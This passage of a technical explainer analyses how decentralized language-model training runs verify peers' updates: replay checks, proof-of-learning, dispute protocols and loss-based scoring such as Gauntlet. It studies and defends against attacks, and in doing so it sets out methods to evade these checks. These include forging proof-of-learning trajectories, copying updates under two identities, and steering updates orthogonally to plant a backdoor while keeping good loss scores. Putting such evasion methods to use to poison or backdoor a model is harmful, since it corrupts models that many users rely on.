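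checks. If the push is as long as a typical rounding difference, nine checks are enough, or about 144 steps with one validator among sixteen peers. If it is a tenth as long, the peers need 900 checks and about 14,400 steps. Attackers could change direction to avoid this, but their pushes would then partly cancel too.

Gorbunov and colleagues describe earlier methods, from 2018 and 2021, that add up each worker's gradients over time and remove workers whose sums stray too far from what random noise would produce. They criticize the proofs for assuming that the noise never exceeds a fixed limit. That assumption is unrealistic for noise from random batches but much more reasonable for rounding. Subtracting the recomputed gradient also removes the batch noise entirely, so a test on the differences could detect much smaller pushes than a test on the gradients.

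A persistent difference doesn't prove an attack, because a card that always adds in the same order may make similar errors every time. The peers would therefore need separate measurements for each type of card. They would also have to combine results from different validators, any of whom might lie. To verify an accusation based on 900 checks, everyone would have to repeat all 900 using the weights from each step, which for ALBERT-large would mean keeping about 65 GB of old weights.

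## Checking updates made of many local steps

BTARD's peers exchange gradients after every training step, which is too slow for a very large model on ordinary internet connections. If a model has 72 billion weights at four bytes each, one gradient is 288 GB, and each of twenty peers would upload about 547 GB per step. At 110 megabits per second, the upload would take eleven hours. In the Covenant-72B run, each peer instead trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent a compressed pseudo-gradient. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round.

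A validator can check a pseudo-gradient by repeating the 30 steps, but this requires information that a BTARD validator doesn't need, and some of it exists only on the peer's machines.

### What only the peer has

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a training method in which all peers start each round with the same weights. Each peer trains its copy for 30 steps on its assigned data, then subtracts its final weights from the starting ones to get its pseudo-gradient, Δ. The peers exchange compressed pseudo-gradients, average them and use the result to update the shared weights.

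For the 30 local steps, peers use the optimizer AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the latest gradient entry, they change as follows:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

AdamW then moves the weight against m/√v, apart from small corrections. The averages m and v carry over between rounds, so after 30 steps about 21% of v still comes from earlier rounds (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). A validator that started both averages at zero would therefore get a different result from an honest peer, even with the right weights and data.

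Compression adds another private record. The peer divides the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 values, keeps the 64 largest in each chunk and rounds each of them to a 2-bit value. With 12 bits to mark its position, each value takes 14 bits, so the whole message is about 2 GB, or 1/146 of the full size. (Uploading 2 GB at 110 megabits per second takes 143 seconds. The 70-second average therefore suggests faster connections, or a limit that applied to each graphics card separately.)

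The peer stores what it didn't send in an error-feedback buffer, e, and adds most of it back in the next round:

sent = compress(0.95e + Δ)

new e = 0.95e + Δ − sent

Suppose a chunk has only four values, and the peer sends the largest one without rounding it:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-gradient, round 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sent | 5 | | | |
| Buffer after round 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
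| Pseudo-gradient, round 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With 0.95 of the buffer added | 2 | 3.85 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Sent | | 3.85 | | |

A validator that repeated the second round without the buffer would expect the peer to send 2 for weight 1 and wrongly accuse it.

To repeat a round of Covenant-72B, a validator would need the following, assuming four bytes per number:

| Needed for replay | Who has it | Size |
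|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start of the round | Every peer | 288 GB |
| Learning rates and number of steps | Every peer | Negligible |
| Training data | Public, with a share assigned to each peer | Depends on the batch |
| Order in which the peer used its data | The peer, unless a public seed determines it | Negligible |
| AdamW's two averages | The peer | 576 GB |
| Error-feedback buffer | The peer | 288 GB |

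A BTARD-style batch seed would make the data order public. The averages and the buffer are harder to deal with, because an attacker could give the validator an invented buffer that made its false message look correct. Each peer would therefore have to publish hashes of its averages and buffer at the end of every round, and the validator would check that the next round started from the same state.

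Even with these hashes, a false buffer could do harm over many rounds. Suppose an attacker adds a harmful vector to its buffer in one round and escapes a check. The attacker sends only 64 of every 4,096 values per round, so the vector could take 64 rounds to leave the buffer, or almost a day at Covenant-72B's pace, while the unsent part shrinks by 5% per round. A validator checking any of those later rounds would find that every message followed correctly from the published state. Emptying all the buffers on a public schedule would limit the damage, but honest peers would lose their unsent values.

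### Rerunning three steps out of thirty

Repeating a whole round takes a validator as much computation as the peer spent on it. In partial replay, the validator reruns only a few steps. The peer hashes its weights and AdamW averages before the first step and after every later one, then publishes all the hashes before the random draw. The validator picks three steps at random, obtains the state before each one, reruns the step and compares the result with what the peer committed to. (On mixed hardware, the comparison needs reproducible arithmetic or a tolerance.)

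If f of the 30 steps are false, the chance that the validator picks at least one of them is

1 − C(30 − f, 3) / C(30, 3)

where C(a, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from a.

| False steps | Chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 97% |

An attacker needs to falsify only one step, because the pseudo-gradient depends on where the weights start and finish, and one false step can move them anywhere. A project should therefore plan for the 10% figure.

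In the run with sixteen peers, seven attackers and one validator, the chance of catching a given false update falls from 3.75% with full replay to 0.375%. If the group didn't change, each attacker could send about 267 false pseudo-gradients before being caught, instead of 27. Sending 267 would take nearly four days at Covenant-72B's pace.

For the same amount of computing, however, partial replay is at least as good as full replay at catching cheats. Checking three steps takes a tenth of the work of replaying a peer's whole round, so the validator could check three steps from each of ten peers instead. On average, it would catch single false steps just as often, and attackers with ten false steps about seven times as often.

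The validator must also check the compression, or an attacker could do all 30 steps correctly and then send something else. This takes much less work than checking the steps, because peers compress each chunk separately. If the peer commits to its chunks with a hash tree, the validator can ask for the final weights and old buffer values of 500 random chunks. This data comes to about 16 MB, and if 1% of the chunks are false, the validator has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

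### Moving the stored states

Partial replay saves computation but can require more data than full replay. A full replay starts from weights that the validator already has, so the peer sends only its AdamW averages and a sample of its buffer. To rerun a step from the middle of the round, the validator also needs the peer's weights at that point. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, the uploads would be:

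| Steps rerun | Data to upload | Time at 110 megabits per second | Chance of catching one false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 576 GB | 12 hours | 100% |
| 3 in a row | Up to 864 GB | 17 hours | 10% |
| 3 scattered | Up to 2.6 TB | 52 hours | 10% |

Three consecutive steps are easier to check than three scattered ones because the validator needs only one starting state. If the validator picks at random from ten fixed blocks of three steps, it is as likely to catch a single false step as it would be by checking three scattered steps. But if an attacker packs ten false steps into four blocks, the chance of catching at least one falls from 72% with scattered steps to 40% with a block.

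All these transfers take much longer than a 20-minute round. While a peer uploaded 864 GB, the run would complete about 50 more rounds, and an attacker could send a false pseudo-gradient in each one. Storing the weights and averages as 16-bit numbers would halve the delay, which would still be far too long.

Keeping the states ready also requires a lot of storage, since thirty of them would take up 26 TB per round. A peer could instead store only the state at the start of the round and retrain from there to whichever step the validator asked for, but this works only if its own hardware gives exactly the same result each time.

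Hashing also takes time. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model on an Apple M3 processor. At that speed, hashing a 72-billion-parameter model would take about 135 seconds, while one of Covenant-72B's training steps takes 40. Peers would have to split the hashing among several processors or do it less often.

Partial replay is much more practical for small models. For ALBERT-large, the weights and AdamW averages would take about 216 MB, which a peer could upload in 16 seconds.

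### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced partial replay in *Proof-of-Learning* as part of a method for proving that someone had trained a model. They intended it mainly for settling disputes over stolen models, but also suggested using it to check untrusted workers in distributed training.

The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples it used, their signatures and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier later loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next k steps and accepts the result if it is within a distance δ of the next saved set. To save work, it checks only the few largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the training data). Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest updates tend to be small and that forgeries would contain unusually large ones.

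Their experiments show why the verifier needs the intermediate weights. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-20, for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and batches. They measured how far the repeat drifted from the original and divided this distance by the distance between two independently trained models. The ratio was 0.001 after one step but 0.955 after the whole run, because tiny hardware differences had grown until the repeat was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model.

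Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Their method alters the training examples so that they appear to produce a chosen sequence of weights. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) agreed that the scheme was insecure, but found that one version of this attack would not converge and that another worked only if the attacker could choose a long interval between saved weights. The verifier should control that interval.

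Fang and colleagues then found two simpler attacks. In both, the attacker takes a stolen model and draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen ones.

One attack exploits the fixed tolerance, δ, and requires no training. Suppose the line is 100 units long and δ is 1. The forger saves 201 points along the line, each half a unit from the last, and claims to have trained with a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats a section, its weights barely move and end up half a unit from the next saved point. That is within the tolerance, so the forgery passes even if the verifier checks every section.

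The other attack exploits the rule for choosing which updates to check. If the forger knows that the verifier checks the five largest updates in each epoch, it makes five genuine updates with a high learning rate and fakes all the smaller ones. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the verifier always chose the genuine updates.

A volunteer run can block both attacks more easily than a verifier examining a finished model can. The run can set the learning rate and batches, so a peer can't claim to have used a learning rate near zero. If peers publish their hashes before a random draw chooses which steps to check, they can't know which steps to do honestly. Peers can't work backwards from the finished weights, because nobody has them yet.

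The tolerance is harder to fix. Fang and colleagues suggest making it proportional to the shorter of the two updates, the submitted one and the repeated one. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it was the best possible rule. A proportional tolerance also lets small errors build up over a round. Suppose an attacker pushes by 1% of a step's length, always in the same direction, at all 30 steps. If the honest steps point in unrelated directions, their total is only √30 times as long as one step. The pushes then add up to

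30 × 1% / √30 ≈ 5.5%

of the whole update, although each step passes a 1% check. Replaying the whole round would reveal the total push, but rounding differences would also have 30 steps in which to grow.

Checking a sample of updates is guaranteed to catch a false update only if any false update would make at least one sampled update fail. Fang and colleagues could not find a way to choose such a sample and left the question open. Random selection avoids this problem but gives only a probability of detection. That probability is more useful in a volunteer run, where an attacker has to escape detection over many rounds, than in a dispute over one finished model. The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making proof-of-learning robust to attack as future work.

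### Settling a dispute by finding the first difference

Once a validator accuses a peer, BTARD has every peer repeat the disputed work. For a Covenant-72B pseudo-gradient, every peer would have to obtain hundreds of gigabytes of private state and then spend a 20-minute round repeating the work. Gensyn's Verde protocol narrows the disputed work to one operation.

In Verde, a client pays at least two trainers to run the same machine-learning program. If their answers differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong, using an approach that Canetti and colleagues developed for ordinary computer programs. The approach works because, if two parties start from the same state and finish in different ones, there must be a first step at which they differ.

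Suppose two trainers disagree about a 30-step round, and each sends the referee its hash for every step. The hashes match through step 17 and differ at step 18, so the dispute is about step 18. For longer jobs, the trainers save only some states, then rerun the section where their hashes diverge, saving more states. With 20 saved states at each level, four levels are enough to find the disputed step among 25,000. Arun and colleagues calculate that each trainer has to repeat less than 6% of the job. Saving 100 states at each level cuts this to under 1.1%, but for an 8-billion-parameter model it raises storage from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

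The trainers then break step 18 into its individual operations, such as matrix multiplications, in an agreed order. They hash each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ. There are three possibilities:

- If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the model's specification.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting state or to an earlier operation on which they agreed.
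- If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee runs that operation itself.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power and memory required to run the model. With a cryptographic proof, the referee would not have to rerun anything, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. They cite a system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a 125-million-parameter network.

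Verde guarantees the correct answer only if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them are dishonest and give different answers, the referee still proves all but one of them wrong, then accepts the remaining false answer. If they all give the same false answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it.

In a volunteer run, Verde could therefore reduce the computation needed to check an accusation, but it would not make accusations more likely, because a validator that covers for an ally raises no dispute. When an honest validator does accuse a peer, the others could compare the two parties' hashes to find the single operation in dispute and rerun only that. Both parties would have to start from a state that the accused peer had already committed to, and honest machines would have to produce identical results. Arun and colleagues have implemented the dispute protocol, but they leave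 running the referee on a blockchain such as Ethereum to future work, partly because Ethereum has no built-in support for floating-point numbers.

### Replay in IOTA and Psyche

IOTA avoids transferring a peer's private state for each check by having peers share their states at regular intervals. Each peer, called a miner, trains a few layers of the model. At every full synchronization, miners with the same layers share their complete weights and optimizer states. Quinque and colleagues explain that newcomers and validators can then copy an existing miner's state. To check a miner, a validator starts from the same state as the miner and processes the same inputs.

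The validator compares its results with the miner's using cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Quinque and colleagues say that the validator must reproduce the work "to a chosen threshold", but their description of the check doesn't specify one. Even a threshold of 0.99 would accept a result containing an error 14% as long as the correct result and at right angles to it. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a miner could double every value in a correct result and still score 1. IOTA would need a separate check to catch that.

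Small differences can arise even between honest machines, for example if one skips an input. A miner's pay depends on how many backward passes (the calculations that produce gradients) it successfully processed while a validator was monitoring it, and this score expires after a set time.

Quinque and colleagues described IOTA for its launch in 2025 and call their results preliminary. The initial version includes replay and uses the shortest possible monitoring period so that each validator can cover more miners. It does not include CLASP, a planned method for estimating each miner's contribution from how the loss changes when different miners process the data.

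Psyche's replay check was still a plan when Nous Research described the network. In *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, Nous's partner LambdaClass proposes using a similarity measure to compare results, which would allow for hardware differences, but acknowledges that the system must still detect real faults.

Psyche compresses its updates by sending only the sign and position of selected values. This might make comparisons easier, because rounding is most likely to flip the signs of values near zero, and compression usually leaves those out. A validator could count how many signs and positions match, although a small difference could still change which values are selected.

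Psyche's 40-billion-parameter Consilience run used DeMo, an optimizer that sends an update after every step. This removes the 30 local steps, but there is still private state because DeMo also keeps a buffer of what it has not yet sent. According to Lidin and colleagues, Consilience admitted only approved participants, so it could rely on vetting instead of replay.

Replay also prevents participants from improving on the training recipe. Quinque and colleagues accept that IOTA's miners can't yet change the algorithm, because validators have to reproduce their work. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) object that verification and proof-of-learning don't allow for a peer that does better than instructed, for example by training on extra data. A validator would find a mismatch and treat the better update as false.

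## Scoring contributions by how much they lower the loss

A replay check would reject improvements that are worth encouraging in a network that pays its participants. A peer competing for money might process extra data, tune its learning rate or write faster code, and the project would get a better model for the same number of rounds. These networks therefore test whether an update helps the model, rather than whether the peer followed instructions, by applying the update to a copy of the model and measuring the loss before and after.

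### Zeno

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, proposed a test of this kind for training with a central server. The server waits for every worker's gradient, then draws a few fresh training examples and gives each gradient u a score:

score = loss(x) − loss(x − ηu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here x is the current weights, η is the learning rate and ρ is a small constant. The first two terms measure how much the loss would fall if the server applied u alone. The last term penalizes long vectors, because a small wrong gradient does less harm and honest gradients can cancel it more easily.

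Suppose a model has one weight, x = 4, and its loss is x²/2. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, the values in Xie and colleagues' main experiments, the correct gradient of 4 scores 1.51. The reversed gradient, −4, scores −1.69, and an excessively large gradient of 200 scores −140.

The server drops a fixed number of the lowest-scoring gradients and averages the rest. Workers can't tailor their gradients to the test because the server draws the examples after the gradients arrive.

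Zeno tolerates a majority of attackers, as long as at least one worker is honest and the server drops at least as many gradients as there are false ones. It also works when different workers turn bad at each step, which would defeat BTARD's bans. This is possible because the server measures the loss itself and doesn't have to infer the truth from what the workers send, but it means everyone has to trust the server.

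Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, of which 8 or 12 were faulty, and averaged the results of ten runs. The faulty workers either computed gradients from false labels or all sent the same reversed gradient. When 12 workers sent the reversed gradient, training failed completely with every method except Zeno. When eight did, even a plain average worked well, because the reversed gradients were no larger in magnitude than the honest ones and the honest majority outweighed them. The tests therefore provide little evidence about attackers who design a gradient to earn a high score.

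Scoring 20 gradients took less computation than one worker used to compute a gradient from 100 examples. The server tested 21 sets of weights on four examples each, for a total of 84 loss calculations.

Xie and colleagues' bound on the average squared gradient under Zeno includes a term that does not shrink with more training, although they say Zeno converges as fast as training without faults. With 20 workers, 12 of them faulty, and 12 gradients dropped, the bound levels off at a quarter of V, the upper limit on the noise variance of one honest gradient.

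### How Gauntlet rates a peer

Gauntlet, which Lidin and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a similar test in a network that anyone can join. It runs on Bittensor, whose scorers rate the other participants. In each round, a scorer picks a few peers at random and calculates a loss score for each:

loss score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

θ stands for the shared weights, Δ for the peer's pseudo-gradient and L for the loss on a random sample of the training data. The step β is smaller than the learning rate because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that larger steps produced more negative scores and less consistent rankings. Their first run applied only the sign of each entry in the combined update, so the scorer also takes signs before testing a peer. (The paper's pseudocode uses the full learning rate at this point instead of β.)

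A peer's loss score changes a lot from one round to the next, even if the peer does nothing differently. But within a single round, ranking the peers by loss score usually put the better contributions first. Gauntlet therefore keeps only the ranking and feeds it into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. As in chess ratings, beating highly rated opponents raises a peer's rating more than beating weak ones. The scorer can then compare two peers even if it has never tested them in the same round.

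A loss score can't reveal who did the work. Peers upload their updates to cloud storage that the others can read, so a lazy peer could copy a good update and submit it before the deadline. To detect this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own share of the data in every round. The scorer measures the loss score twice, once on the assigned data and once on random data, and updates a running data score:

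new data score = γ · old data score + (1 − γ) · (+1 or −1)

It adds +1 if the update lowered the loss more on the assigned data and −1 if it lowered the loss more on the random data. An honest peer has trained on its assigned data, so its update should usually fit those examples better.

Many more peers go through a set of quick checks in each round, always including those whose updates are currently in use. The scorer checks that the update arrived within the time window and has the right format. It also checks that the peer's copy of the model hasn't drifted, by comparing two weights from each tensor (a block of weights) with its own:

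synchronization score = average difference between the weights / learning rate

Because the run applied only signs, every update moved each weight up or down by exactly the learning rate. The score therefore roughly counts the updates a peer has missed, and a peer fails if its score exceeds 3. It undercounts when updates in opposite directions cancel out. If the directions were random, a peer would have to fall about fifteen updates behind before its average difference passed 3.

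Each failure multiplies the data score by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to 24% of its value. As written, the rule also moves a negative data score closer to zero, so a suspected copier would gain slightly by failing a check.

The final peer score is the data score times the OpenSkill rating. To divide the reward, the scorer subtracts the lowest peer score from every peer's score, squares the results and gives each peer a share in proportion to its square. Squaring favours one strong peer over several weak ones. A peer six points above the lowest gets a weight of 36, while two peers three points above the lowest get nine each. Someone with ten graphics cards therefore has a reason to run them as one peer.

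For training, the scorer uses only the fifteen highest-scoring peers and weights them equally.

### One round with a copier

Suppose a scorer tests three peers on the same random data. A and B train honestly, and C uploads a copy of A's update. The losses and ratings below are invented, and γ is 0.9.

| | A | B | C (copies A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on random data | 3.000 → 2.990 | 3.000 → 2.985 | 3.000 → 2.990 |
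| Loss score on random data | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Loss on assigned data | 3.020 → 3.004 | 2.980 → 2.960 | 3.010 → 3.001 |
| Loss score on assigned data | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Result of the comparison | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Data score | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.20 → 0.08 |
| OpenSkill rating after the round | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Peer score | 11 | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| Share of the pay | 28% | 72% | 0% |

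C copied A's update, so both lower the loss on random data equally and would earn the same pay from the loss score alone. But A didn't train on C's data, so on average the copied update lowers the loss there no more than on random data, and in this round it lowered it slightly less. C gets nothing because it has the lowest peer score, and an honest peer in last place would also get nothing.

In other rounds, C will win the comparison by luck. Its data score will fluctuate around zero, typically by about 0.23. An honest peer that wins 90% of its comparisons will settle at around 0.8, well above a copier's usual scores, but one that wins only 60% will settle at around 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from a copier's score. The test works well only if the scorer uses enough data for the honest peer's advantage to show.

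Someone with two identities could also get around this check. Peers may train on more than their assigned data, so that person could train a single update on both shares and upload slightly different versions under the two names. Each version would probably fit its assigned data better than random data, so both identities would get a good rating for the same work. Squaring the scores wouldn't discourage this, because neither identity would have a low score.

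### Two runs with open participation

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train Templar-1B, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register with any hardware. The scorers tested five peers per round. The standard training script processed about 400,000 tokens per peer per round, but a peer with a fast graphics card had time to process more.

Lidin and colleagues compared Templar-1B with a model they trained in the usual way, using the AdamW optimizer and the equivalent of fifteen peers running the standard script. The two models scored almost the same on three tests of common sense and basic science. Both scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, and Templar-1B scored 71.4 against 71.9 on PIQA and 59.2 against 58.9 on ARC-Easy. Templar-1B's loss fell faster in the first half of the run, which they take as a sign that peers processed extra data or tuned their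 settings, as the incentives intended. They couldn't measure how much data peers used, but estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the AdamW model. Templar-1B may therefore have needed more computation to reach the same level.

In a separate simulation, a peer that processed 800,000 tokens per round soon had a higher rating than one that processed 400,000, and the rating of a peer that had fallen three rounds behind dropped below both. The simulation included no malicious peers.

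For Covenant-72B, in March 2026, Lidin and colleagues made two changes to Gauntlet. They gave a negative score to any peer whose update lowered the loss more on random data than on its assigned data, and they had the peers rescale updates relative to the median length so that no peer could dominate the average with a very large update.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and the run used 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20. At least 70 different identities contributed, and the number of participants may be higher because an identity on Bittensor can change owners. Fewer peers took part than planned, so the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps mid-run to give the model time to reach its planned number of tokens.

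The next table compares Covenant-72B with two models trained in data centres, LLM360 K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, and with INTELLECT-1, which was trained over the internet by approved participants. Each figure is the percentage of questions a model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
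| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B beats LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests and K2 on three. Its lead on MMLU depends on roughly the last 90 of its 6,190 training rounds, when the peers switched from ordinary web text to a selected mix that included instructions, code and mathematics. Before the switch, it scored 62.5, behind both data-centre models.

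These are respectable results for the amount of training, but the comparison models are old. In issue 449 of his newsletter *ImportAI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". A rival company, 0G Labs (2026), disputes the claim that Covenant-72B was the largest decentralized run, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025.

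### Why good benchmarks don't show resistance to attack

The benchmarks can't show whether a model turned out well because the defences worked or because nobody attacked. In BTARD's experiments, Gorbunov and colleagues knew who the attackers were, what each one sent and how the same model performed without them, but nobody has comparable information about Covenant-72B.

About 31% of submitted updates went unused, but some of these came from peers with slow connections, weak updates or faulty setups, so the figure doesn't measure how common attacks were. Most participants also had a financial reason to behave well. Each had to supply at least eight expensive graphics cards and earned money for useful work, so sabotage would have cost a lot and only damaged a model of modest value. A more valuable model might attract more determined attackers.

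Lidin and colleagues report that giving every update the same length "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers" in the 1.2-billion-parameter run. They give no figures for this, and neither run included a controlled attack.

### What happened after Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, the company behind the run, announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a network he claimed he no longer ran. According to Dare, Steeves suspended payments to Covenant's subnets, took away the company's control of its community channels and sold tokens in a way that put pressure on it. Dare and Steeves both co-wrote the paper that introduced Gauntlet.

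Steeves's first public replies didn't address these accusations, and BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed them. If they are true, one person could stop the pay of everyone on a subnet, regardless of their scores. Dare said his team would keep working on decentralized training elsewhere.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that, after the split, other participants restarted the subnet from its open-source code and renamed it Teutonic. In April, they were planning to start training a trillion-parameter model in mid-May. BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain services, and its article describes only the plan.

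Training on Bittensor has continued in other subnets. According to the press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (BrandingBuzz.Agency, 2026), more than 70 subnet teams attended a conference in Montreal in late September. One of them, Chutes, announced a training run for an 8-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards, at a reported cost of $6,500.

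### Updates that lower the loss and still do harm

For a small step, the loss score depends almost entirely on how far the update points along the true gradient, g:

loss score ≈ β · ⟨g, Δ⟩

If we ignore the step in which Gauntlet takes signs, the part of an update orthogonal to g has almost no effect on the score. Honest updates have a large orthogonal part because of batch noise, and an attacker can replace that part with one of its choosing.

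Take the earlier example in which one peer's gradient is ten times as long as g. The part that points along g has length 1, in units of g, and the noise at right angles has length 9.95. An attacker could keep the useful part and replace the noise with a vector of the same length in a direction of its choice. The update would have the same length as an honest one and roughly the same expected loss score. If seven of sixteen peers all chose the same direction, they would shift a plain average by

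7/16 × 9.95 ≈ 4.4

times the length of g at every step. With recomputation and a 1% tolerance, the same seven peers could shift it by only 4.4% of that length.

The attack requires a good estimate of g, which the attackers could get by processing more data than an honest peer does. They also have to pass the assigned-data test, but that test records only which of two numbers is larger, so they might need to keep only a small part of their honest noise. The chosen direction also can't raise the loss much on ordinary text. A backdoor meets that condition because a random sample of training data will hardly ever contain its trigger. Gauntlet's selection and rescaling would change the size of the shift, and nobody has measured how well the attack would work in practice.

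Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system is vulnerable to malicious behaviour that the incentives don't detect. They note that many of the more sophisticated defences add substantial overhead or slow training.

### A trusted peer that turns bad

Lidin and colleagues also admit that a single bad update can do damage before the peer's score falls. Part of the problem is that the scorer tests so few peers. If it tests five of 25 active peers per round, any given update has an 80% chance of going untested. A peer with a good record could therefore send an average of four harmful updates before one is tested. The quick checks would still run on that peer every round, but they cover only timing, format and synchronization.

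The first bad result may not remove the peer either. Gauntlet keeps only the ranking, so an update that would wreck the model counts the same as one that comes last by a small margin. The data score may not fall at all, since a harmful update can do equally badly on assigned and random data. A scorer could fix much of this by excluding any update whose loss score is far below zero, without waiting for the rating to fall.

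The way the peers combine the updates limits the damage in the meantime. In Templar-1B, they scaled each of the fifteen updates to the same length, averaged them and applied only the signs, so a huge update had no more influence than a normal one. But taking signs can also magnify a small contribution. If the other fourteen updates nearly cancel out for some weight, the attacker's update alone determines the direction in which that weight moves, and the weight still moves by the full learning rate.

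### Paying for an immediate drop in the loss

A peer earns more if its update lowers the loss now, but such an update isn't always best for the finished model. For example, a smaller learning rate often lowers the loss quickly because the weights fluctuate less, but it can slow later progress. A peer that discovered this could raise its rating while slowing the run, without meaning any harm. Lidin and colleagues recognize that peers trying to increase their pay might send faulty contributions in good faith.

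Templar-1B is at most a hint of the problem. Its early lead over the AdamW model did not produce clearly better final results, but because the amount of data is unknown and no runs were repeated, we can't tell whether short-term tuning was the cause. Rescoring an update several rounds later would better test its lasting value, but by then the peers would have combined it with many others, and its effect would be difficult to separate.

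### Reliance on the scorer with the most stake

Bittensor combines the ratings of several scorers to decide how much each peer earns. For Templar-1B's training, however, Lidin and colleagues kept the first version simple by letting the scorer with the highest stake choose the fifteen peers and provide the saved copies of the model from which newcomers start. Peers had to use that scorer's list, or their models would drift from the scorer's and fail the synchronization check.

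A dishonest scorer in that position could fill the list with its allies. It could reach that position by buying enough stake, and stake on Bittensor is already heavily concentrated. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could decentralize both jobs. Any replacement would have to make the scorers agree on one list in every round, even though they test different peers on different data and so won't produce the same ratings.

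The dependence on a reference model was partly deliberate. An earlier version let peers' and scorers' models diverge somewhat, which made it hard to tell whether a poor loss score came from a bad update or from a difference between the models.

### Scoring and recomputation compared

Scoring is far cheaper for updates made of many local steps. Replaying a round of Covenant-72B means repeating all 30 steps and obtaining hundreds of gigabytes of private state. A scorer needs only the compressed update, which the peer uploads anyway. It measures the loss at most four times, before and after the update on two sets of data. Measuring the loss takes about a third of the work of a training step on the same examples, so if each measurement used one full training batch, the total would be

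4 × 1/3 ÷ 30 ≈ 4.4%

of the work of a replay. Smaller samples would cost less but make the scores noisier. The gap is narrower when peers send a gradient after every step, as in BTARD, because a replay then covers only one step.

Differences between graphics cards are much less of a problem when scoring by loss. Rounding changes the loss slightly, but it will rarely change which of two updates lowers the loss more, and a changed ranking won't get an honest peer banned.

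Recomputation gives much stronger proof of wrongdoing than a loss score does, because any peer can confirm a mismatch if honest machines get identical results. A low score might come from an attack, a difficult sample of data, a slow machine or a failed experiment, so Gauntlet cuts a peer's pay and influence instead of banning it immediately. An attacker whose updates score well enough can stay for the whole run, whereas BTARD's attackers risk a ban each time they send a false gradient.

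Scoring, like recomputation, can miss poisoned training data. If the scorer draws its sample from the poisoned dataset, it will reward peers for learning from the bad examples. Using a separate, clean sample might help it detect an update that does badly on clean data, but it would still be unlikely to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

Scoring gives peers much more freedom to choose their own hardware, software, extra data and local settings, without asking anyone or revealing what they changed. It is less clear how much the model gains from this. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that, after the 72-billion-parameter run, the team found that participants had little room to optimize once they had paid for their B200 cards, and that performance no longer improved as it had in earlier, smaller runs. The team planned to open more of the training method to competition,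 including the search for better model designs.

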